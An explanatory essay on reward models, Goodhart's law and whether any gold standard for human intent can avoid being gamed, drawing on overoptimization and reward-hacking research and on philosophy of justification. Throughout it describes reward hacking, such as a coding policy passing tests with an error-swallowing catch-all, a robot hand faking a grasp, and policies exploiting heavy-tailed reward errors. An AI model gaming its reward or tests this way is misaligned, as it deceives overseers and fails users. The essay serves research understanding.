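# Can any gold standard for human intent avoid becoming another gameable proxy?

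## What does it mean to check a reward model against what people intend?

A reward model scores another model's outputs the way people would score them. Developers of language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the set of methods that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant that follows requests. They train the reward model on data because nobody can write a formula for a good answer by hand. For this reason, Lambert calls the data "the proxy signal" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of what matters. Here, what matters is intent, which is what the people the assistant serves want from it, as opposed to any record or score of what they want.

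Training starts from comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. Developers collect thousands of these choices and fit the reward model so that its scores predict them, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modeling. For two responses to the same prompt, it reads:

$$\Pr(\text{first beats second}) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

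Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the reward model's scores for the first and second responses, and the left side of the formula is the probability that a person prefers the first response. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95 percent chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a developer could add ten to every score without changing the probabilities. The scores have no natural zero, and their units don't measure human satisfaction.

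The policy is the model that writes the responses. A developer can improve its output with best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most reinforcement learning recipes add a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

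In both methods, the scores decide which outputs survive. This selection pressure makes gaming possible, where a policy scores higher without serving intent any better, whether or not anyone planned it. This worry is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", taking the idea from a chapter by Keith Hoskin.

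### Four standards for a coding assistant

Suppose a developer must choose one of several candidate reward models to train a coding assistant with. A user has written that the nightly export job keeps crashing and asks for a fix. One response traces the crash to a malformed date and handles that date. The other wraps the whole job in a catch-all that ignores every error, so the job finishes each night but some rows silently go missing. The user wants the first response. To find out which reward models score the response the user wants higher across many such requests, the developer needs a standard to compare the scores with, and four are available.

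Rater preferences are the cheapest human option. They record which response looked better to a hired person who read both, probably for a few minutes and without running the job. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labels also reflected the instructions labelers received, the setting of a paid job, and the preferences of the researchers, who wrote those instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. A smooth explanation of the catch-all may win such a comparison because the missing rows only turn up weeks later, when someone else sees them.

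A senior engineer would probably spot the catch-all. Expertise matters. Gehrmann (2025) observes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that automatic scorers already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations still improve them. But experts willing to judge long outputs are hard to hire, and the developer will get hundreds of reviews instead of the tens of thousands that raters would have supplied. A review also records whether this engineer would accept the change, not what the user wanted but never wrote down, such as leaving the date format alone because another team depends on it.

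Developers train directly on test results, which seem objective. In *RLAnything* (2026), the policy's reward on coding tasks is the share of unit tests that its code passes. But a test covers only what its writer thought to check. If the test for the export job checks only that the job finishes without an error, both responses pass. Tests also don't measure whether the explanation makes sense or the change touches more files than it should, so a developer with a good test suite may still want a reward model. *RLAnything* also rewards the tests it generates, giving a correct test more reward the more faulty programs it catches. Calculating that reward requires somebody to already know which tests and programs are correct.

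A stronger model can act as a judge, scoring or comparing every output at any hour. Its verdict reflects how it applies its instructions and what it learned about good code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training on AI feedback replaces a compressed version of human values with a compressed version of another model's approximation of them, including its blind spots. If the judge learned from raters who liked smooth explanations, it may also score such explanations higher.

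The check is simple with any of these standards. The developer takes pairs of responses that the reward model has not seen, identifies which response in each pair is better by the standard, and counts how often the reward model scores that response higher.

### Three gaps between a reward model and intent

Reward models that score 90 percent on such a check could have quite different faults. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers optimize hard against an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In the discussion under leogao's forum post of the same name, a participant distinguished three levels at which a reward model is a proxy.

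The fitting gap lies between the data and the reward model. Even on the kind of comparisons it was trained on, the model reproduces the raters' choices imperfectly, because it is too small or saw too few examples. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as normal, with the "human" reward model generally lying outside the set of functions that the fitted model can represent.

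The new-input gap appears when the policy changes. Raters compared responses from an early policy, but the reward model must score responses from a later one. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit and keep raising its scores after extra length stops helping.

The intent gap is the difference between the data and what people meant. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. The people watching chose the clips in which it seemed to hold the ball, so a reward model could match their choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior.

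More data and a larger model close the fitting gap but not the intent gap. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training settles where σ of the score difference between two responses equals the share of raters who preferred the first, a condition that doesn't involve intent. If 60 percent of raters prefer the catch-all because its explanation reads well, the perfectly fitted reward model gives the catch-all a lead of about 0.4 points. A less accurate model might have missed that preference and ranked the real fix first. The condition also doesn't constrain scores on responses unlike any that the raters saw. Larger models may extrapolate better in practice, but a good fit to the old comparisons does not guarantee it.

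Checking a reward model against fresh labels from the same raters misses the same errors. Suppose the raters label 100 new pairs, choosing the response that serves intent in 85 and falling for something like the catch-all in the other 15. Reward model A matches the raters' choice on every pair. Reward model B picks the better response in all 15 pairs that fooled the raters, but the worse one in five of the other 85.

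| | Agreement with the raters | Agreement with intent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 100 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Reward model B | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The developer can see only the first column and picks A. Ten thousand more pairs would make that choice more confident and no better.

These invented numbers depend on the errors being systematic, because the reward model learns a mistake only when raters share it. If each rater instead erred at random 15 percent of the time, the majority would still favor the right response on every pair, and with enough labels the errors would average out.

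Anthropic's version of the check is sensible but has the same limit. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, its researchers split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy has exploited some quirk of the model it trained against. But both halves came from the same pool of comparisons, so a preference for confident prose throughout that pool would raise both scores without making them diverge.

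### What "gold" means in research papers

A gold standard is the measure people treat as correct when they check other measures against it. Research on reward models often uses the term without claiming more than that. Human labels cost too much for experiments that need very many of them, so Gao and colleagues used a synthetic setup in which the "ground truth is defined to be" the output of one particular reward model with 6 billion parameters. That gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. As they optimized against the smaller models, the gold model's score rose and later fell.

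The setup makes the fitting gap and the new-input gap measurable because the gold model can score any response at any time, but it sets the intent gap to zero by definition. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from the InstructGPT work, so it had learned from hired labelers, including their oversights. Gao and colleagues state this as the main limitation of their study. In his post on the paper, leogao went further, writing that the mismatch between labels and intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. His estimate of the proportion is a guess that the experiment could not have tested.

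Later papers used "gold" more loosely. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model again stands in for human annotators. The paper explains that such models are usually much larger than the ones under study in order to imitate how human preferences are too complex for the smaller network to capture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train no separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's verdicts "as a proxy for gold reward", even though gold reward is already a stand-in for human judgment.

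Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use the term more carefully. They began with pairs of stories on Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the preferred one. On 21,000 such pairs they trained a 32-billion-parameter "Gold evaluator", which agreed with the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 held-out pairs. The Gold evaluator then labeled stories to train smaller judges, and those judges trained the policies, which left two models between the votes and the policies. Raychev and colleagues call the evaluator a "learned anchor" and say they have not established it as a measure of writing quality. The 79 percent agreement doesn't settle whether it is one, because noise in the votes may explain some of the disagreement, and some of the agreement may come from features that make a story popular on Reddit without making it good.

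Even if Gold is treated as the truth, agreement with it on fixed pairs poorly predicted which judges would train better policies. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with Gold more often than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced policies with higher peak ratings from Gold in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive overall. The result is still a problem for developers choosing a reward model, because accuracy on fixed pairs is the measure they are most likely to have.

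### The same difficulty in older text metrics

Researchers in machine translation and summarization met this problem before anyone trained a reward model for a chatbot. To score generated text automatically, they built metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. They then used these metrics as rewards. Gehrmann recounts that models trained this way produced text that was not fluent but scored well because it contained the right words. Researchers added terms to the reward and later switched to metrics that compare meaning, which reduced the problem considerably.

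Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names, since both take in a text and give it a score that should match human judgment. Yet the two research communities rarely cite each other, with citations across the fields making up less than 10 percent of the total. To show why this matters, he ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a recent benchmark for reward models. In 86 percent of English-to-Chinese comparisons, it picked the translation that humans had rated higher, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, however, CometKiwi scored 59 percent and GPT-4o 77 percent.

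His other experiment bears more directly on what a check can establish. SEAHORSE is a collection of over 100,000 human judgments of summaries, including whether the source article supports each summary. Gehrmann gave language models from 2025 the same instructions as the human raters. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with the human answers, compared with 0.59 for an older metric trained on SEAHORSE's own data. Two of the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, although human raters had agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text, so a developer who consulted both would have learned less than from two independent judges.

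He also allows that quirks in the human annotations may explain why the language models did worse. A metric trained on those annotations could have scored well by learning the quirks, while a judge that read the summaries more accurately lost points. The correlations don't show whether this happened. Someone would have to reread the disputed summaries and decide whether the annotators or the language models had judged them correctly, and that person's verdicts would then be the standard.

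## What does the regress argument say, and is it valid?

The person who rereads the disputed summaries can be wrong too, and checking that person takes yet another set of verdicts. The regress argument extends this worry to every standard a developer could use, and adds that standards get worse with use. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody observes intent directly.
2. Every standard is a record of something else, such as a choice, a review or a test result, and it differs from intent on some outputs.
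3. Developers select outputs, models and training methods by whatever they evaluate with.
4. Enough selection favors the outputs on which the record and intent differ.
5. Therefore, no standard stays trustworthy once developers use it.

The first two premises are fairly uncontroversial. Wang and colleagues write the true objective as a function that nobody observes, and they call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which that function ranks outputs. They also define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy's score, but the size of that gap means little when a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Order is therefore the right thing to compare, and "differs" should mean that the standard ranks at least one pair of outputs the wrong way round.

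People disagree more about the premise on selection. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes the strong claim that a sufficiently strong optimizer "eventually games any fixed model of correctness". The paper exempts reality itself, which a system can predict but supposedly cannot game. The export job is a problem for that exemption because somebody still has to choose which real events count as success. A developer can run the job and see it really finish without an error while the rows are still missing.

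### Two separate regresses

The argument combines two regresses that need different answers. In the validation regress, people trust a standard because it agrees with another standard, which must itself be checked against a third. In a comment on Kaj_Sotala's 2020 forum post *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested that anyone who writes down a "true goal" and a "proxy" has probably written down two proxies of different quality. The same problem arises in ordinary engineering. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats a language-model judge as a proxy and measures its drift by its false-pass rate, which is how often it passes work that ground-truth labels mark as failed. This rate is useful, but its accuracy depends on the labels being right.

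The decay regress happens over time. A developer adopts a standard and uses it to select policies until the selected policy scores well without serving intent. The developer then replaces the standard, and the same thing happens with the replacement.

The coding assistant can have either problem without the other. Suppose the developer hires a senior engineer to review 300 responses from the finished assistant, solely to show customers how good it is. Nobody trains on the reviews or uses them to pick a model, so no policy adapts to them and they don't become a worse measure of quality. A customer can still ask how anyone knows the engineer judged correctly, and then ask the same about whoever checked the engineer.

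Suppose instead that the users review the assistant's last 1,000 fixes themselves, and everyone accepts their judgments as final. The test suite's results match theirs on all 1,000, so no validation is left to do. The developer then trains on the test suite for a month, and the new policy learns to pass by writing a job that ignores every error. The users can still see that this isn't what they wanted, but the tests no longer detect it. When the developer adds a test that counts rows, the policy learns to write blank rows.

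A final authority whom everyone trusted would end the validation regress, but the test suite would still decay unless that authority also reviewed each new batch of fixes. Selecting less aggressively would slow the decay, but it wouldn't establish whether the engineer was right.

### An old problem about justification

The validation regress is a version of an old problem in epistemology. If reasons justify a belief only when other reasons justify them, the chain has to end somehow or go on forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes how foundationalists stop at beliefs that need no further support, coherentists let beliefs support one another, and infinitists accept an endless chain. It traces the view that the chain cannot be infinite to the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus. The developer can likewise treat the engineer's verdict as final, check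 the engineer against a judge and the judge against the engineer, or keep hiring reviewers of reviewers. The value of mutual checking depends on whether the engineer and the judge make the same mistakes.

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explains the difficulty with an image from Descartes. Sorting a pile of apples into good and bad is easy because people already know how good apples look and taste. Sorting beliefs is harder. It takes a method, and to test the method we check whether it keeps the good beliefs, which requires knowing which ones are good. Chisholm separates two questions, "What do we know?" and "How are we to decide whether we know?" For the coding assistant, they become "Which responses serve intent?" and "How can anyone tell?"

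A skeptic holds that nobody can answer either question because each answer depends on the other. Chisholm uses the term "methodists" for people who start with a method and accept its results. A developer who says the tests decide is a methodist, and Chisholm objects that such a criterion is "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time completely arbitrary". He prefers particularism, which starts from clear cases and works out the method from them.

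Particularism has a good case here. Nobody needs a validated standard to see that a user with a crashing export job doesn't want rows to disappear. If a standard ranks the catch-all first, the standard is wrong on that pair. Chisholm quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on a traveler who follows a wrong road without suspicion until it leads into a coal pit, when even a poor judge can see the mistake.

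The evidence for the decay regress relies on this kind of judgment. People know that the robot hand gamed its reward because someone looked again and saw that it wasn't holding the ball. Anyone who cites such cases to show that standards fail can't also claim that nobody can ever tell what serves intent.

But not all cases are clear. Someone who knows about the missing rows can easily judge the catch-all, but a 4,000-line change to a payments system may be hard for anyone to judge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* adds that particularism begs the question, since its starting cases are assumptions. Chisholm agreed and wrote that the problem "has no solution". The entry also describes reflective equilibrium, in which people start with a set of judgments and revise them until they fit together. A developer can do this with cases and rules. If a nightly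 job only feeds a rough dashboard, the user may want it to skip a bad row, and then the developer has to revise the rule "never ignore an error".

### When a regress is harmless

Philosophers call a regress vicious when it counts against the theory that produces it, and not every regress does. Every natural number has a successor, for example, so the numbers never end, and few people object. An endless chain of earlier causes is harder to accept because there is good evidence that past time is finite.

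The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses borrowed sugar to explain the worry about endless chains. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar that nobody has lost. Trust in a standard raises the same problem if each standard is trusted only because of the next one.

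The entry then discusses the philosopher Ricki Bliss, who argues that an endless chain can explain why each member has some property without explaining why anything has it. Most of a developer's questions are about particular members, such as whether this reward model overrates confident prose or is worse at Python than the last one. The engineer's reviews can answer these without anyone finishing the chain first, as long as the engineer is reliable on those points. The regress becomes vicious if the developer claims that the assistant serves intent in general and offers the chain of checks as the whole proof.

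The decay regress is a more practical problem. Brakes are useful even though drivers have to keep replacing the pads, and replacing standards could be just as routine, unless a standard decays long before anyone notices or a single failure does irreversible damage before the standard is replaced. A developer would need to know how quickly the standard decays, which the premises don't specify.

### Defining intent as the standard

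The quickest way to stop the regress is to define "intent" as whatever the standard measures. Gao and colleagues did this openly when they defined one reward model's output as the ground truth. Under that definition, the standard can't differ from intent, so it needs no validation and no policy can game it. The definition is fine in a study of how one score changes while a policy optimizes another.

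It does limit what such a study can show. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports that best-of-n selection by a learned verifier eventually lowered the gold reward, while selection by running the code kept raising it. This is evidence against the learned verifier, but not evidence that reality is immune to gaming, because neither result would reveal a difference between the chosen gold standard and what users want.

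For a product, defining a good fix as one that passes the tests changes the question. By that definition, the catch-all is a good fix and the user with the missing rows has no grounds for complaint, but the user will complain anyway. Instead of asking whether the response serves what the user wants, we now have to ask whether passing the tests does, which is no easier to answer.

Sometimes, though, people want what they measure. *Goodhart as epistemologist* gives the example of a thermostat, which both measures and targets temperature, yet temperature is still a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The essay interprets Goodhart's law as a claim about proxies for the hidden internal states of complex systems, such as an economy. The thermostat is a counterexample to the popular slogan that a measure fails whenever it becomes a target. For a measure to fail, it must also differ from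 what people want. The request "Sort these numbers" may state everything the user wants, as a thermostat setting does, but a user who writes "Fix the export job" has many wishes about the result and has written down only one.

### From "differs" to "useless"

A standard can differ from intent without any policy being able to game it. Even if it can be gamed, policies may not have learned how yet, and a standard that has been gamed may still be worth using. The regress argument therefore needs separate evidence that a standard can be gamed, that it has been, and that it is no longer worth using.

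Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a difference makes gaming possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

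Here *J* is the average total reward that a policy earns. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom differs from what the owner wants but is still unhackable, because to gain a proxy point the robot must clean a room worth at least as much as the kitchen it might skip. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

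The two-room proxy becomes hackable if policies can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide about the attic. The proxy gives the first robot 1 point and the second an average of 0.5, but the owner gets one clean room from the first and an average of 1.5 from the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite set of policies, however, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. A developer choosing among five finished models might therefore have a flawed standard that never ranks a worse one above a better one.

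Gaming a measure also takes effort. In the discussion under *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, a commenter recalled confessing to a professor that he passed exams by studying old papers instead of the subject. The professor replied that a well-made exam allows only cheating so intelligent that the cheater could have passed fairly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) includes a similar condition in its version of Goodhart's law. Under enough pressure, an optimizer tends to satisfy the signal instead of the objective if it can learn the signal and satisfying it takes less effort than meeting the objective. The paper recommends deterministic checks on the grounds that they are "not cheaper to satisfy than to obey", but that depends on the check. A test that only looks for an error message is deterministic, and the catch-all passes it with very little effort.

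Training on a hackable proxy may never take the harmful step. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open whether limited optimization of a hackable proxy is safe. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement too restrictive and argue that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold of true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. An assistant that occasionally writes a catch-all but otherwise improves a lot on its starting point would not meet this definition.

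The argument as stated fails at its last step, from a gamed standard to a useless one. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant describe a simple model in which each score is the true value plus random noise. Choosing the highest-scoring outputs also selects for noise that raised their scores, so their true value is predictably lower than their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with an inexact metric. Yet the chosen outputs are still better, on average, than outputs chosen without the score. All four premises can hold in this model. The conclusion follows if "trustworthy" means that developers can take scores at face value, but not if it means that selecting by the score helps.

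Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as selection on a score becomes more and more extreme:

| Outcome | What happens under extreme selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays correlated with the goal, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
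| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The outcome is benign if the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with a strong outcome, in which extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the goal and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Both cases fit the premises of the regress argument, so a developer has to learn something about the errors to know which one applies.

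### Knowing only that a measure is a proxy

The fact that a measure is a proxy is not by itself a reason to hold back from maximizing it. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong writes the true objective as *U*, the proxy as *V* and the difference as *W*, so that *U* = *V* + *W*. If an agent knows *V* and considers every possible error exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out on average. The expected value of *U* is then *V*, so the agent should maximize the proxy as if it were the goal.

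Armstrong then adds one piece of knowledge, that maximizing the proxy does worse by the true objective than some default policy. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same comparison as their threshold. Armstrong's added knowledge rules out many possible errors, and those that remain no longer cancel. The agent should now maximize *V* plus the average of the remaining errors, which is generally a different target from *V* alone. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore more hopeful than his title, because just expecting this kind of failure reduces it, though he says this knowledge isn't enough to find the right goal.

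A small example shows the effect and its weakness. Suppose the coding assistant's starting policy scores 14, and two trained policies, P and Q, score 20 and 19. Each score is independently 4 points too high or 4 points too low, with equal odds. The developer should pick P. Then the developer learns that P serves users worse than the starting policy. This is possible only if P's true value is 16 and the starting policy's is 18. Q still has an expected value of 19, so the developer switches to Q.

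One of the first commenters under Armstrong's post objects to this kind of switch, arguing that unless the agent knows something about the structure of the errors, it will find a very different policy that exploits the proxy in some other way. If Q also hides errors and its score is 4 points too high, it is worth only 15, and the developer should have kept the starting policy. Another commenter objects that nobody can calculate *W*, because people know *U* only through measurements. Someone replies that knowing a measure can be manipulated in extreme circumstances is still much better than nothing.

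A longer comment gives an example without manipulation. Someone's true objective is *x* + 2*y*, but *y* has always been 10, so they never noticed that it matters and use *x* as their proxy. Both quantities draw on one pool of resources and can't add up to more than 20. At the start *x* is 2, and the true objective is 22. Raising *x* to 10 uses up the pool and brings the objective to 30. After that, every unit of *x* takes away a unit of *y*, and when *x* reaches 20 the objective has fallen to 20, below where it began. This person couldn't work out that they should stop at 10 just from knowing that one term is missing and that the two compete for resources. If the pool had been fully used from the start, they shouldn't have raised *x* at all, and if *y* had been worth less than *x*, they should have kept going to 20.

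## How much is lost when developers select against an imperfect standard?

The damage from selecting by an imperfect standard depends on how the standard diverges from intent. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen and note that they often occur together.

The regressional variant comes from random noise in the scores. If a judge scores 1,000 fixes for the export job, the highest-scoring one is probably good but probably also overrated.

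The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where an old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary fixes, those that change fewer lines may tend to be better because they disturb less code. But a developer who selects hard for short changes could get a one-line fix that turns off the export job.

In the causal variant, the standard and value are correlated for a reason that the developer's intervention doesn't affect. For example, careful programmers write both good fixes and comments. If the developer rewards comments, the assistant will write more of them without taking more care.

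The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals. A company selling a coding model to the developer might find out which tests will decide the purchase and train its model to pass them. A capable enough policy could similarly game its own reward model. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this, because they thought their models were too weak to do it.

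### Selecting on a noisy score

The loss from the regressional variant is simple to calculate. Suppose each response has a value *V*, how well it serves intent, and an error *E*, so its score is *U* = *V* + *E*. *V* and *E* are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The developer draws 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

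Variances of independent quantities add, so *U* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since *V* and *E* have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given total. The winner's score therefore consists, on average, of about 2.3 in value and 2.3 in error.

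When the variances differ, the expected value is a different share of the score. Gao and colleagues give the general formula, which for averages of zero becomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, their variance would be 9 and value would account for a tenth of the score's variance. The winning score would average about 10.3 and the winner's value about 1.0. The score would be badly inflated, but the developer would still do better than by picking a response at random, which would yield an average value of 0. In this model a higher score always means a higher expected value, so selecting harder never lowers the winner's expected value.

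A developer with a perfect standard would have selected a response worth 3.24 on average, so the developer whose scores contain equal amounts of value and error still loses about 29 percent of the possible gain.

### Errors with heavier tails

The result changes if very large errors are much more common than very large values. On a bell curve, a value above 4 is about 43 times as rare as one above 3. Suppose instead that the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* of at least 1. An error above 40 is then less than twice as rare as one above 30. These errors average 2 instead of 0, but adding 2 to every score doesn't change which response wins.

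With value still on a standard bell curve and independent of the error, the winner's expected value is roughly:

| Responses drawn | With bell-curve errors | With heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Among ten responses, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically about 4, so a high-value response can still outscore one with a large error. Among 1,000 responses, the largest error is typically about 38, while the highest value is about 3.2. The response with the largest error then nearly always gets the top score regardless of its value, so selecting it is little better than picking at random.

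*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails than value does, the expected value of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the average without selection as the threshold rises. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", where "catastrophic" means only that selection eventually gains nothing. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, expected value keeps growing with the threshold, provided that value has no upper limit.

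### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent this

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability that the new policy π gives each response *y* with the probability that the starting policy π₀ gave it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Best-of-*n* moves the policy by log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 0.19 nats for best-of-2 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. In reinforcement learning, the developer maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, so β is the penalty per nat.

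Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can get around this penalty when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, the starting policy writes a response with an error above 1,000 about one time in a million. A new policy could write such responses one time in 100 and otherwise behave as before. Errors above 1,000 average 2,000, so the average score would rise by about 20. The KL divergence would be only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2.

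If a policy instead writes a response with an error above one million once in 100,000 times, the average score again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence drops to about 0.00015 nats. The reward grows with the size of the error, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the response originally was. Value doesn't improve in either case, because these responses are no better than average.

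The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case value might grow too. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the problem but can create another. If a stock-trading agent's reward stops counting gains and losses beyond some limit, the agent has no incentive to pursue larger gains or avoid larger losses.

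Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments language models process) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would move about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 points.

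This is somewhat reassuring about these two models, but a search can cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also guarantee a good result only if errors are independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where errors depend on value. Value follows a standard bell curve, responses with values between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The error averages zero at every level of value, so the standard isn't biased for or against good responses. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from the middling responses, because error can raise only their scores. The expected value can't exceed 1, however hard the developer selects.

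### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

The best-known measurements date from 2022, when Gao and colleagues optimized against reward models trained on labels from their synthetic gold model. Their policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. They measured how far it had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

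$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty per nat. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the formula to hold close to the starting policy.

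Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the outcome well. In a blog post on its early work with tasks such as summarization, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning could typically also move a policy by about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

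β fell smoothly as reward models grew, so developers could optimize against larger ones for longer. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy (6 billion parameters) gained less from optimization because it started out better, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this setup, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

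Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

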